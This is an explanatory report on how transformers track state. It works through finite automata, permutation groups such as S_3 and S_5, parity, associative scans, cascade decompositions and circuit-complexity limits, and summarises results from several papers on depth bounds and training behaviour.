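# How trained transformers track state: finite automata, permutation composition and parity

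## State tracking as the composition of maps

State tracking is the task of keeping the current condition of something up to date through a series of changes. People do it when they follow a card game, and computers do it when they run a program. Researchers have studied it closely in transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models, because a transformer has a fixed number of processing stages however many changes its input describes. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) reports that language models usually read a single event correctly but have difficulty composing events, since the state after any event depends on every event before it.

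In the shell game, the simplest case, a dealer hides a ball under one of three cups and swaps the cups two at a time, and the player must say where the ball is. *MET-Bench* (2025), which tests how well models track entities in text and images, includes this game. The state is the ball's hidden position, and each action swaps two positions.

A harder version puts a different object under each cup and asks the player to locate all of them. Suppose the objects are A, B and C, from left to right. The dealer swaps the left pair, which gives BAC, then the right pair, which gives BCA, then the outer pair, which gives ACB. Object A has gone from position 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. A player who watched only A knows that it is back where it started, but doesn't know that B and C have changed places.

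### From symbols to maps

The formal object behind the game is a semiautomaton. It consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and symbol. From a starting state q_0 and inputs σ_1, …, σ_T, the states follow by the rule

q_t = δ(q_{t-1}, σ_t).

An automaton is a semiautomaton with outputs attached to its states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) uses "simulation" to mean the task of producing the whole state sequence q_1, …, q_T from the inputs.

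The rule updates the state one symbol at a time. For a fixed symbol σ, δ(·, σ) is a map from Q to Q. For example, "swap the left pair" is the map 1→2, 2→1, 3→3, wherever the ball is. Composing the maps for a sequence of symbols gives a single map from starting states to final states, so tracking the state amounts to composing the maps and applying the result to q_0. In this report, products run from left to right, so xy means x first and then y.

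Liu and colleagues also write this with matrices. They number the states and represent the current one by a vector with a 1 in that state's position and 0s elsewhere. Each symbol becomes a square matrix with a single 1 in every column, and the row of that 1 gives the state that the column's state moves to. An update multiplies the vector by a matrix, and a sequence of updates multiplies it by a product of matrices.

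The maps formed by composing those of a semiautomaton's symbols, together with the map that changes nothing, form a monoid, which is a set with an associative multiplication and an identity element. If every element also has an inverse, the monoid is a group. The word problem for a monoid is to find the product of a sequence of its elements. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) treat state tracking in a finite world as this problem. Each update to the world is an element, the outcome of all the updates is their product, and a solution must work for sequences of any length.

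Composing maps requires keeping track of more possibilities than following the ball does. A system with n states allows up to n^n maps, of which n! are invertible, so the ball's three positions allow 27 maps, 6 of them invertible.

### Four running examples

The parity automaton has two states, 0 and 1. Input 1 toggles the state and input 0 leaves it unchanged. Merrill and colleagues describe it as a world with a single light switch. If the automaton starts in state 0, its state is 1 exactly when the number of 1s so far is odd. For example, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 produce the states 1, 1, 0, 1.

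The flip-flop is a one-bit memory. It too has states 0 and 1, but its inputs are "write 0", "write 1" and "keep". The inputs "write 1", "keep", "keep", "write 0", "keep" produce the states 1, 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Current state | Parity, input 0 | Parity, input 1 | Flip-flop, keep | Flip-flop, write 0 | Flip-flop, write 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both machines have only two states, but they behave very differently. The parity automaton's final state depends on every 1 in the input, however early, but not on the order of the inputs. The flip-flop's final state depends only on the latest write. The parity automaton's maps form a group because the toggle is its own inverse. The flip-flop's maps form a monoid but not a group, because "write 1" sends both states to the same state and no later input can recover the previous one.

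*Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) turns the flip-flop into a language task. A string alternates between instructions (write, read or ignore) and bits, and the bit after each "read" must equal the bit after the most recent "write". After "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read", the next bit must be 1.

The third example is the shell game with all three objects. A permutation is a reordering of n objects, and S_n is the group of all such permutations, so S_3 has six elements. A string of digits represents a permutation. The first digit is the position that the object in position 1 moves to, the second digit is the position that the object in position 2 moves to, and so on. Swapping the left pair is 213, swapping the right pair is 132 and swapping the outer pair is 321. The transition table for these inputs, starting from the order ABC, is as follows.

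| Current state | Order of the objects | After 213 | After 132 | After 321 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 | ABC | 213 | 132 | 321 |
| 231 | CAB | 132 | 321 | 213 |
| 312 | BCA | 321 | 213 | 132 |
| 213 | BAC | 123 | 312 | 231 |
| 132 | ACB | 231 | 123 | 312 |
| 321 | CBA | 312 | 231 | 123 |

The digits give the positions of objects A, B and C, in that order, and the letters list the objects from left to right. In state 231, A is in position 2, B is in position 3 and C is in position 1, so the letters are CAB.

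S_5, the fourth example, works the same way with five objects and 120 states. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) gives the example of applying 42315, which swaps the first and fourth objects, and then 12534, which moves the third object to fifth place and shifts the last two one place to the left. The object that began in position 1 goes to 4 and then to 3. The others go 2→2→2, 3→3→5, 4→1→1 and 5→5→4. The product is 32514, so objects that began as ABCDE end up as DBAEC.

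### Composing permutations by hand

The dealer's three swaps are L = 213, R = 132 and O = 321. We find LR by following each position through L and then R: 1→2→3, 2→1→1, 3→3→2. So LR = 312. Following these results through O gives 3→1, 1→3 and 2→2, so LRO = 132. Objects B and C have changed places, as in the cup example.

We can also compute the product starting from the other end. RO sends 1→1→3, 2→3→1 and 3→2→2, so RO = 312. Putting L in front gives 1→2→1, 2→1→3 and 3→3→2, which is 132 again, so (LR)O = L(RO). Composition is associative for maps of any kind, because the brackets only determine which part of the sequence we compute first. We can therefore find the combined effect of the last thousand swaps without knowing where any object was before them.

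The order of the factors does matter. RL sends 1→1→2, 2→3→3 and 3→2→1, so RL = 231, whereas LR = 312. The first object ends up on the right after LR and in the middle after RL. Because permutation composition does not commute, counting how often each swap occurred is not enough to find the final arrangement.

### The parity of a permutation

A tally of swaps does determine a permutation's parity. Every permutation is a product of swaps, and it is even if the number of swaps is even and odd if the number is odd. The same permutation can be built from swaps in many ways, but they all give the same parity. To see why, call a pair of objects inverted if it stands in the reverse of its original order. Exchanging two neighbours changes the number of inverted pairs by exactly one. Exchanging two objects d places apart takes 2d − 1 exchanges of neighbours, which is an odd number, so every swap changes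 whether the number of inverted pairs is even or odd. The original order has no inverted pairs, so a permutation with an even number of them can arise only from an even number of swaps, and one with an odd number only from an odd number of swaps.

If one permutation takes a swaps and the next takes b, together they take a + b, so their parities add. Li and colleagues write even as 0 and odd as 1, which makes the parity of a product the sum of its factors' parities modulo 2. The product is odd if the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations, and these can be counted in any order without composing anything. In the example from S_5, 42315 is a single swap and 12534 takes two, so the product is odd. In the table for S_3, the first three states are even, the last three are odd, and each swap leads from one group to the other.

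The parity of a bit string is whether it contains an odd number of 1s, while the parity of a permutation is a property of a single reordering. Replacing each permutation in a sequence with a bit, 1 for odd and 0 for even, gives a bit string whose parity is the parity of the permutations' product. Knowing this parity rules out half of the possible products, leaving 3 of 6 in S_3 and 60 of 120 in S_5.

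### Why permutations stand in for code, chess and stories

Nobody needs a language model to shuffle five letters. Researchers use the task because other kinds of state tracking contain it. Merrill and colleagues make the point with Python, where one line can exchange the values of two variables. Because every permutation is a product of swaps, each one translates into a fixed block of such lines. The product of 42315 and 12534 becomes this program:

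```
a, b, c, d, e = "A", "B", "C", "D", "E"
a, d = d, a    # 42315
c, d = d, c    # 12534, first swap
d, e = e, d    # 12534, second swap
```

After the last line, the five variables hold D, B, A, E and C, the same order that direct composition gave. Translating each permutation into code takes only a table lookup, so the translation does none of the composing. Any method that finds the final values for every program of this form therefore also solves the word problem for S_5, so evaluating code is at least as hard as composing permutations.

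Their argument for chess is similar but needs a more elaborate construction. A black rook and four black queens on a8 to e8 represent the five objects, and a fixed sequence of moves swaps two of them. Swapping the pieces on a8 and c8 takes twelve moves, six of which only shuttle a white piece between a1 and b1. The rook ends on a8 exactly when the first object has returned to the first place. The construction depends on a notation that gives only the source and target squares; standard notation also names the piece, which may make tracking easier. The difficulty of tracking state in stories also depends on the format. A story in which Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each hold a coin and keep trading encodes S_5, but Merrill and colleagues note that an earlier, widely used entity-tracking format is not this hard.

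Conversely, Li and colleagues explain that a theorem David Barrington proved in the 1980s lets one convert the simulation of any finite automaton into the tracking of permutations of five or more objects. (The S_5 problem is complete for the circuit class NC1.) This makes S_5 a worst case for the whole family, so it is worth studying but not necessarily typical.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) develops this objection by classifying the assignments in a program according to the monoid each kind requires. Overwriting a variable with a new constant requires a flip-flop. Adding a constant to a variable, as in x = x + 5, requires counting modulo a prime. Only assignments between variables, such as swaps, involve the non-commutative groups that make S_5 hard. The simpler kinds may well be closer to what language models meet in practice.

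Tracking state in real code can also be harder than composing permutations. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) point out that a sequence of permutations shows every update in full, while a program may branch on a random number or on the reply of an outside service. A reader of such a program has to track a probability for each possible state, which the results on permutations don't address.

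### Transformers and recurrent networks

A transformer receives its input as a sequence of tokens, usually one per input symbol in these experiments. It turns each token into a vector of numbers, adds information about the token's position, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which has two parts.

Attention is the part that moves information between positions. At position t it computes a score s_{tj} for every position j up to and including t, converts the scores into weights

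α_{tj} = exp(s_{tj}) / Σ_{i≤t} exp(s_{ti}),

and outputs the weighted average Σ_{j≤t} α_{tj} v_j, where v_j is a vector computed from position j. The weights are positive and sum to 1. When all the scores are equal, the output is a plain average of everything so far; when one score stands far above the rest, the output is close to a copy of a single vector. The attention is causal, meaning that later positions get no weight. A layer usually runs several such averages, or "heads", side by side.

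The other part is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feedforward network that transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing vector, so earlier results remain available to later layers. After the last layer, a classifier makes a prediction from the vector at each position.

Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, which it applies at every position. A longer input therefore makes the computation wider but not deeper. Liu and colleagues observe that a transformer can process thousands of tokens with as few as six layers.

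A recurrent network keeps a hidden vector h and updates it once per token:

h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t),

where u_t is the vector for token t and g is the same learned function at every step. This has the form of the semiautomaton's own rule, and if g can represent δ, the network can follow the states for as long as the input lasts. A transformer could imitate it by carrying out the t-th transition in the t-th layer, at the cost of one layer for every step.

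The difference appears in training as well. Merrill and colleagues trained several kinds of network on three groups of 60 elements each: addition modulo 60, which is commutative, and two non-commutative groups, including A_5, the even permutations of five objects. A one-layer recurrent network learned all three at every length they tried. On the two non-commutative groups, transformers needed more layers to pass 90% accuracy as the sequences got longer. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, attribute the contrast to the information each design can access. A recurrent network keeps only its current hidden vector, so it has to fold each update into the state on arrival. A transformer can look back at all the inputs at any time and recompute the state, and nothing in its design favours a rule that it could reuse from one step to the next.

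### Labels at every position or only at the end

Experiments on state tracking also differ in how much of the answer the network receives in training. Ebrahimi and colleagues illustrate the options with addition modulo 5 on the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4. With a label at the end only, the network reads the five numbers and learns from the single answer 0. With a label at every position, it learns to output the running totals 2, 3, 3, 1, 0, each at the moment it reads the corresponding number. (They test a third format, chain of thought, in which the model writes out the running totals after reading the whole input and can then read back what it has written.)

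Networks trained to compose permutations usually get a label at every position. For example, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, train their networks to predict every running product of sequences of 100 group elements. Merrill and colleagues chose this format because it supplies more supervision and makes the correct function as easy as possible to learn. If a network still fails, that is strong evidence of a real difficulty, but success is weaker evidence about language models because ordinary text rarely gives the full state after each change.

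Siems and colleagues fine-tuned a small pretrained transformer, Qwen3-0.6B-Base, to predict the text of Python sessions that encode sequences from S_5. Each session was 64 commands long, with print statements that revealed part of the current state. When they put print statements at every fourth command instead of every command, the model rapidly lost track of simple swaps, and it did not learn the task when arbitrary permutations replaced the swaps.

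## Tracking state in few layers by combining steps in pairs

Because composition is associative, a transformer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. Each layer doubles the number of updates that a stored product covers, so twelve layers can cover 4,096 updates, rather than the 12 they would cover at one update per layer.

### What counts as a shortcut

Liu and colleagues call such a solution a shortcut. They define it for a family of networks, one for each sequence length T, where the network f_T simulates a given semiautomaton on all input sequences of length T. The family is a shortcut if the depth of f_T is o(T), meaning that the depth divided by T goes to zero as T grows. A depth of √T meets this condition, but a depth of T/2 doesn't, because the ratio stays at 1/2.

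The definition alone also admits some uninteresting solutions. A network of constant depth could memorize the answer to every input, but there are |Σ|^T inputs, or about 5 × 10^47 for three possible swaps and 100 steps. Alternatively, each of √T layers could carry out √T consecutive transitions with a single table lookup. For 100 swaps, this takes ten layers with tables of 3^10 = 59,049 entries, but for 10,000 swaps it takes 100 layers with tables of 3^100 entries, which is again about 5 × 10^47. Liu and colleagues therefore also require the width to grow at most polynomially in T, |Q| and |Σ|, which rules out both solutions.

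A shortcut in the computational sense gives the right answer on every input of length T and reduces only the depth. Elsewhere in machine learning, a "shortcut" is usually a misleading cue. For example, if the dealer in the training data leaves the ball under the middle cup most of the time, a network that always answers "middle" has learned this other kind of shortcut, and it will fail with a different dealer.

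### Doubling the stretch at each layer

The standard way to combine updates in pairs is the associative scan, a parallel algorithm that Hillis and Steele described in 1986. Write a_t for the map of the t-th update and h_{t,l} for the product stored at position t after layer l. At the start h_{t,0} = a_t, and each layer applies the rule

h_{t,l} = h_{t−2^(l−1), l−1} · h_{t, l−1}.

Suppose that after layer l − 1 every position holds the product of the last 2^(l−1) updates. The position 2^(l−1) places back then holds the product of the 2^(l−1) updates before those. The two stretches meet without a gap or an overlap, so multiplying them, earlier stretch first, gives the product of the last 2^l updates:

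h_{t,l} = a_{t−2^l+1} ⋯ a_t.

If there are fewer than 2^l updates up to position t, that position holds the product of all of them. In each layer, attention retrieves the earlier product, and the MLP multiplies it by the product already at position t.

This example uses a sequence of eight permutations of three objects. The first three are the dealer's swaps 213, 132 and 321. Among the others, 231 moves each object one place to the right, except the last, which moves to the front, and 312 does the reverse.

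| Position | Update | After layer 1 (last 2) | After layer 2 (last 4) | After layer 3 (last 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 213 | 213 | 213 |
| 2 | 132 | 312 | 312 | 312 |
| 3 | 321 | 312 | 132 | 132 |
| 4 | 231 | 132 | 213 | 213 |
| 5 | 321 | 213 | 321 | 231 |
| 6 | 132 | 231 | 213 | 321 |
| 7 | 312 | 321 | 231 | 213 |
| 8 | 132 | 213 | 132 | 312 |

At position 8, layer 1 fetches 312 from position 7 and computes 312 · 132 = 213. Layer 2 fetches 231, the product of updates 5 and 6, from position 6 and computes 231 · 213 = 132. Layer 3 fetches 213, the product of the first four updates, from position 4 and computes 213 · 132 = 312. Objects that started in the order ABC therefore end in the order BCA. Composing the eight permutations one at a time gives the same result.

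Every position does this at the same time, so the last column contains all eight running products. The scan takes 17 multiplications, compared with 7 for a step-by-step calculation, but it needs only three rounds. Sequences of 9 to 16 updates need a fourth layer.

### The stored values are maps

Each entry in the middle columns represents the combined effect of several updates, though it looks like an arrangement of the objects. After layer 2, position 8 holds 132, which means that updates 5 to 8 together swap whatever was in the second and third places. Position 8 has no information about the first four updates yet, so the entry cannot show where any particular object is. Li and colleagues also describe the scan as encoding maps from initial to final states, over longer and longer stretches of updates, instead of the states themselves.

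A network that starts in the middle of the sequence has no record of which cup the ball is under, so it has to store where the ball would go from each of the three cups.

Combining steps in pairs works for every semiautomaton, including those whose updates cannot be undone. For the flip-flop, the product of two maps is the later map, or the earlier one if the later map is "keep". Repeating this over longer stretches of the input finds the latest write.

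### The cost in width and precision

Liu and colleagues use the scan to prove that, for any semiautomaton with state set Q, any starting state and any length T, some transformer simulates the semiautomaton with depth ⌈log₂ T⌉, embedding dimension 2|Q| + 2 and MLP width |Q|² + |Q|. The embedding dimension is the number of entries in the vector at each position, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each layer has two attention heads with a combined width of 2|Q| + 2.

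These numbers come from the construction, which stores a map as the list of its values, one for each state, just as 312 lists where three places go. The vector at each position holds two lists, one for the earlier stretch and one for the later, plus two numbers that encode the position. For the ball under three cups, that makes eight numbers.

To compose two maps, the MLP first computes |Q|² indicators, each of which is 1 if the earlier map sends a certain state q to a certain state q′. An active indicator lets through the later map's value at q′, and the final step collects these values into a new list. For three cups this takes nine indicators, whereas a table of all pairs of maps would need 27² = 729 entries. For five states the figures are 25 and almost ten million. (The proof spends four units on each indicator, so the true width is up to four times the stated one.)

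Fetching the earlier map requires attention concentrated on a single position, because an average of several maps is generally not a map. For example, the average of 213 and 132 is the list 1.5, 2, 2.5. Liu and colleagues place the positions at equal distances around a circle. In layer l, one head rotates the circle by 2^(l−1) steps, so that the score is highest for the position that far back, while the other head selects the current position. As T grows, neighbouring points on the circle move closer together and the network needs larger weights to distinguish them, so the theorem's bound on the weights grows slightly faster than T. For some automata, such as parity, attention spread over many positions allows a depth that does not grow with T.

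*Why Depth Matters in Parallelizable Sequence Models* (Heo, Ngotiaoco and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar logarithmic bound for a class of state-space models, which are recurrent networks with a simple linear update. These models can solve any word problem up to length T with at most log₂ T + 1 layers. However, the state in this construction grows exponentially with T in the worst case, so it would fail the polynomial-width condition that Liu and colleagues' transformer meets.

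### One set of weights for every length

Liu and colleagues' theorem gives a different network for each T, because the rotation angles depend on T and on the layer. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that it is so far unclear whether a single transformer could use the construction at every length. They add that it is also unclear whether a standard transformer could use it at all, since it relies on special position encodings and omits residual connections, which add each layer's output to the existing vector.

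Merrill and Sabharwal's own theorem removes both weaknesses. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts. For every regular language, they construct one transformer with fixed weights that recognizes strings of any length n. The transformer repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, then applies nine more layers once.

The network multiplies along a tree. Every position starts active. In each round, every second active position fetches the product from the active position before it, multiplies it with its own and stays active, while the others become inactive. With eight updates, positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 are active after the first round, 4 and 8 after the second, and only 8 after the third. This takes seven multiplications instead of the scan's 17, but it gives only the total product, which is enough to accept or reject a string. When n is not a power of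 two, a marker at the end of the string collects the products left over.

Most of the eight layers are used for bookkeeping. Every round uses the same weights, so no layer can be set to fetch from, say, four places back. Instead, each position counts the active positions up to and including itself and checks whether the count is even. Merrill and Sabharwal show that seven layers can do the necessary division with remainder. The block must also erase its old values, which would otherwise interfere with the next round. If the weights may differ from layer to layer, most of the bookkeeping is unnecessary and a network of 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers is enough.

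*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) constructs a single layer that composes n elements of any finite group when repeated ⌈log₂ n⌉ times. Its MLP is a lookup table with one unit for each pair of group elements, so S_5 needs 14,400 units. The position encodings depend on n, so a single network does not work for all lengths.

TC0 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, and researchers widely believe that the word problem for S_5 lies outside it. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of fixed depth can solve only problems in TC0, even if its width grows polynomially with n or it writes out about log n steps of chain of thought. Repeating layers adds more power than either of these changes. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), transformers that have polynomially many blank tokens and repeat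 their layers on the order of (log n)^d times recognize exactly the class TC^d, in which circuits have depth of order (log n)^d. The case d = 1 includes deciding whether two points in a network are connected, a problem that Merrill and Sabharwal also solve directly.

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) credits Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that log n layers are both necessary and sufficient for regular languages, but they prove only that log n layers are sufficient. The belief about TC0, if correct, rules out a fixed depth, which still leaves depths in between. For example, multiplying four products at once in each layer would halve the number of rounds, though the lookup table would need 6^4 = 1,296 entries for S_3 and about 207 million for S_5.

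### What a given depth buys

If each round of pairwise multiplication takes b layers and everything else takes c, a sequence of length n requires b⌈log₂ n⌉ + c layers. A sequence of 100 updates takes 7 rounds and one of 10,000 takes 14. A 12-layer network can therefore handle only the shorter sequence at one layer per round, and neither at two layers per round.

| | Layers for length 100 | Layers for length 10,000 | Longest sequence with 12 layers |
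|---|---|---|---|
| One layer per round, as in Liu and colleagues | 7 | 14 | 4,096 |
| Two layers per round | 14 | 28 | 64 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, built for each length | 33 | 61 | 2 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, one repeated block | 65 | 121 | none |
| Fit to trained networks on A_5 | about 16 | about 48 | about 55 |

The number of layers per round, b, has a large effect because it divides the exponent in the maximum sequence length, which is about 2^((d−c)/b) for d layers. Merrill and Sabharwal state in their introduction that 32 layers, the depth of some small language models, are enough for strings of length 107, and that 80 layers are enough for length 440,000. These figures allow fractions of a round; with only whole rounds, their formula gives 64 and 262,144.

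The last row of the table comes from experiments in which Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers on A_5 and recorded how far into a sequence the best network of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fit the line d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8, so each doubling of the length required about five more layers. They note that this is close to the four layers per round of their construction. But the subtracted constant weakens the match, since the trained networks reached length 100 with about half the layers that the construction requires. The figure for length 10,000 is far outside the range they tested.

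A construction proves that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) reports that a transformer of fixed depth learned S_5 only up to length 6 and was at chance from length 12 on, even with eight times the training budget. A scan needs only four rounds for 12 updates. Li and colleagues did find signs of a scan in trained transformers. But when Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained transformers with a repeated block on group word problems, the networks typically advanced by a fixed number of positions per repetition instead of doubling the number of positions covered. A construction also doesn't guarantee success beyond the training lengths. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*,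 observe that results about what transformers can express do not explain which regular languages they handle on longer inputs.

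## Which automata can be tracked at a fixed depth

A scan needs another round each time the sequence doubles in length, but some automata can be tracked without a scan, at a fixed depth. A network can find the parity of a bit string by counting the 1s and checking whether the count is odd, and one attention layer can count over any number of positions at once. It can find the state of a flip-flop by looking up the latest write. Counting and looking up, combined in the right order, are enough to track a large family of automata at fixed depth.

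### Counting and looking up in one layer

Liu and colleagues construct a one-layer transformer that counts modulo n. The inputs are numbers from 0 to n − 1, and the state is their sum so far, modulo n. Parity is the case n = 2.

The average of the inputs does not determine their parity. The average of 1, 0, 1, 1 is 3/4, and so is the average of eight bits with six 1s, but the first sequence has an odd number of 1s and the second has an even number. Liu and colleagues therefore put a blank token with value 0 before the inputs and give it, at position t, 2T − t times the weight of a single input. The blank and the t inputs then have a combined weight of 2T at every position, so the output is the sum of the inputs divided by 2T.

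The MLP turns this sum into a remainder by storing the answer for every sum that can occur. This takes 4nT hidden units, or 800 for the parity of strings of up to 100 bits. A sum beyond the stored range has no entry, so longer inputs require a wider MLP. A periodic activation function, such as a sine, would remove the dependence on T. (The construction shows only that suitable weights exist; parity is hard to learn.)

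For the flip-flop, attention has to concentrate on a single position. Position j gets the score c·j/T if it holds a write and c·(j/T − 1) if it holds a "keep", where c is a large number. With the inputs "write 1", "keep", "keep", "write 0", "keep", the scores computed at the last position are 0.2c, −0.6c, −0.4c, 0.8c and 0, so attention retrieves the 0 from the fourth input. Only writes score above zero, and the latest write scores highest. If there has been no write, attention falls on a "keep", whose vector holds the starting state. The two highest scores can differ by as little as c/T, so c must grow slightly faster than T.

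### Cascades of simple parts

A cascade is a sequence of automata. At every step, each one receives the current input and the states of only the automata before it. In 1965 Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved that a cascade of flip-flops and simple groups can simulate any finite automaton.

A simple group is one that does not break up into smaller groups. Any subgroup divides a group into classes of equal size, called cosets. If the coset of a product depends only on the cosets of its factors, the cosets themselves form a group, called the quotient. One automaton can then track the coset and another the position within it. Every group has two trivial subgroups with this property, the whole group and the identity alone, and a simple group has no others. Liu and colleagues compare this decomposition to factoring a whole number into primes.

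Cascades suit transformers because the early layers can compute the first automaton's states at all positions before the later layers compute the second's. The total depth is the sum of the depths needed for each automaton, regardless of input length.

### S_3 as two counters

The three even permutations in S_3 are rotations. The permutation 231 is one step to the right, 312 is two steps, and 123 is none. Each odd permutation is a rotation followed by the swap 213:

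- 213 is zero steps and then the swap.
- 132 is one step and then the swap.
- 321 is two steps and then the swap.

Any arrangement can therefore be described as 0, 1 or 2 steps, followed by a swap if the parity is odd. The steps in a new update come after any swap already in the state. A step to the right after the swap has the same effect as a step to the left before it (213 · 231 and 312 · 213 both equal 321). So the new steps count forwards if the parity so far is even and backwards if it is odd. Liu and colleagues compare this to a car that can drive forward or turn around on a circular road.

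The table applies this to the eight updates from the scan example.

| Update | Steps in the update | Parity before | Signed steps | Total | Total modulo 3 | Parity after | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 213 | 0 | even | 0 | 0 | 0 | odd | 213 |
| 132 | 1 | odd | −1 | −1 | 2 | even | 312 |
| 321 | 2 | even | +2 | 1 | 1 | odd | 132 |
| 231 | 1 | odd | −1 | 0 | 0 | odd | 213 |
| 321 | 2 | odd | −2 | −2 | 1 | even | 231 |
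| 132 | 1 | even | +1 | −1 | 2 | odd | 321 |
| 312 | 2 | odd | −2 | −3 | 0 | odd | 213 |
| 132 | 1 | odd | −1 | −4 | 2 | even | 312 |

The last column matches the scan at every position, but it is computed without composing permutations. One layer counts the odd updates, which gives the parity at each position. An MLP then attaches a sign to each update's steps, and another layer adds up the signed steps. Liu and colleagues' general construction for groups of this kind uses four layers here, two of which only re-encode values at each position. A scan needs more than four layers for more than 16 updates.

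### Solvable groups

A group is solvable if it breaks up into commutative simple groups, each of which is a counter modulo a prime. S_3 breaks up into counters modulo 2 and 3. S_4, with 24 elements, breaks up into counters modulo 2, 3, 2 and 2.

A_5, the group of the 60 even permutations of five objects, cannot be broken into smaller groups. Apart from the identity, it contains 15 permutations that make two separate swaps, 20 that cycle three objects and 24 that cycle all five. A subgroup whose cosets form a quotient must stay the same when an even permutation relabels the objects, so it contains all or none of the 15, of the 20, and of each of the two sets of 12 that make up the 24. Its size must also divide 60. Adding one or more of 12, 12, 15 and 20 to 1 for the identity gives 13, 16, 21, 25, 28, 33, 36, 40, 45, 48 or 60, and only 60 divides 60. A_5 is therefore simple but not commutative,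 and no chain of counters can replace it. S_5 contains A_5 as its even half, so it is not solvable either.

Automata with updates that cannot be undone also need flip-flops. Liu and colleagues call a semiautomaton solvable if all the groups in its cascade are solvable. Suppose the dealer in the shell game sometimes lifts the ball and puts it under a cup of his choice. A network can compute the running products of the swaps without these resets, then look up the latest reset and the running product at that point. If the reset came at time r and P_t is the running product at time t, the swaps since the reset have the product P_r⁻¹P_t. In the table, P_4 is 213 and P_8 is 312, so the last four updates have the product 213 · 312 = 132. A ball that the dealer put under the middle cup after the fourth update ends under the right one.

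### What the general construction costs

Putting these parts together, Liu and colleagues prove that transformers of fixed depth can simulate every solvable semiautomaton (their Theorem 2). For a state set Q, the depth is O(|Q|² log |Q|), with no dependence on T. The embedding dimension and the attention width are 2^O(|Q| log |Q|). The MLP width is

|Q|^O(2^|Q|) + 2^O(|Q| log |Q|) · T,

where the last term comes from the stored remainders.

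These bounds are too large to be practical. The detailed version of the theorem limits the depth to 3|Q|² log₂|Q| + 7|Q|, which is about 64 layers for three states, and a scan with 64 layers could handle 2^64 updates. Fixed depth helps in practice only when an automaton has a much smaller solution, as S_3 does.

Another such automaton is a corridor with a wall at each end, which Liu and colleagues call a gridworld. Its n states are positions in a row, and its inputs are "left" and "right", which have no effect when a wall is in the way. Their Theorem 3 gives a solution with two attention layers for every n and T. The first layer sums the moves as if there were no walls, counting "right" as +1 and "left" as −1. The second layer finds the most recent stretch of these sums that contains n different values. The automaton was at a wall the last time the sum equaled either its highest or lowest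 value in that stretch.

For example, suppose a walker starts at place 0 of four places, numbered 0 to 3, and the moves are right, right, right, right, left, left, right. Counting right as +1 and left as −1, the running sums are 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3. The shortest stretch of sums that ends at the last move and contains four different values starts at the first move. Its highest sum, 4, comes after its lowest, 1, so the walker was at the right wall, place 3, after the fourth move. The sum has since fallen from 4 to 3, so the walker is now at place 2. Following the moves one at a time gives the same answer.

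The second layer needs 2n − 1 heads, one for each possible difference between an earlier sum and the current one. The two-layer construction also assumes the MLP has an operation that picks out a maximum directly. An ordinary MLP would need either depth that grows with log n or width that grows exponentially with n.

### The case against S_5

No one has found a fixed-depth construction of polynomial width for S_5, and there is a strong argument that none exists. The argument is that the word problem for S_5 is as hard as any problem in the circuit class NC1, that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in the class TC0, and that TC0 is smaller than NC1. NC1 contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits of NOT gates and two-input AND and OR gates can solve with depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length. The threshold circuits of TC0 have fixed depth, and each gate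 can read any number of inputs and test whether at least a given number of them are 1. Every problem in TC0 is also in NC1.

The claim about S_5 is Barrington's theorem, and its proof turns gates into permutations. Let the identity represent 0, and let a cycle through all five objects represent 1. For two bits b and c, use the cycles σ = 23451 and τ = 31524. If both bits are 1, the product of σ, τ and their inverses is

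σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹ = 23451 · 31524 · 51234 · 24153 = 35214,

which is again a cycle through all five objects. If b is 0, the identity replaces σ and σ⁻¹, so τ and τ⁻¹ cancel; if c is 0, σ and σ⁻¹ cancel. The four permutations therefore act as an AND gate. Relabelling the objects turns the resulting cycle into whichever one the next gate needs, and a NOT gate takes one further multiplication. A circuit of depth d becomes a sequence of about 4^d permutations, each of which depends on a single input bit. For d = k log₂ n this is n^(2k), which is polynomial. A fixed-depth method for S_5 would therefore evaluate every NC1 circuit at a fixed depth.

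The same trick fails in a solvable group. In S_3, the product σ τ σ⁻¹ τ⁻¹ is always even, so it is a rotation. Rotations commute, so using two of them as σ and τ in another gate always gives the identity, and the AND gates can't be nested.

The permutation 35214 moves the first object and the identity does not, so following that one object is enough to tell them apart. Tracking one ball under five cups is therefore as hard as the full word problem. The smallest non-solvable semiautomaton has five states, not the 60 that Liu and colleagues give, which is the number of elements in A_5. With four states or fewer, every group of maps fits inside S_4, which is solvable, so the semiautomaton is solvable too.

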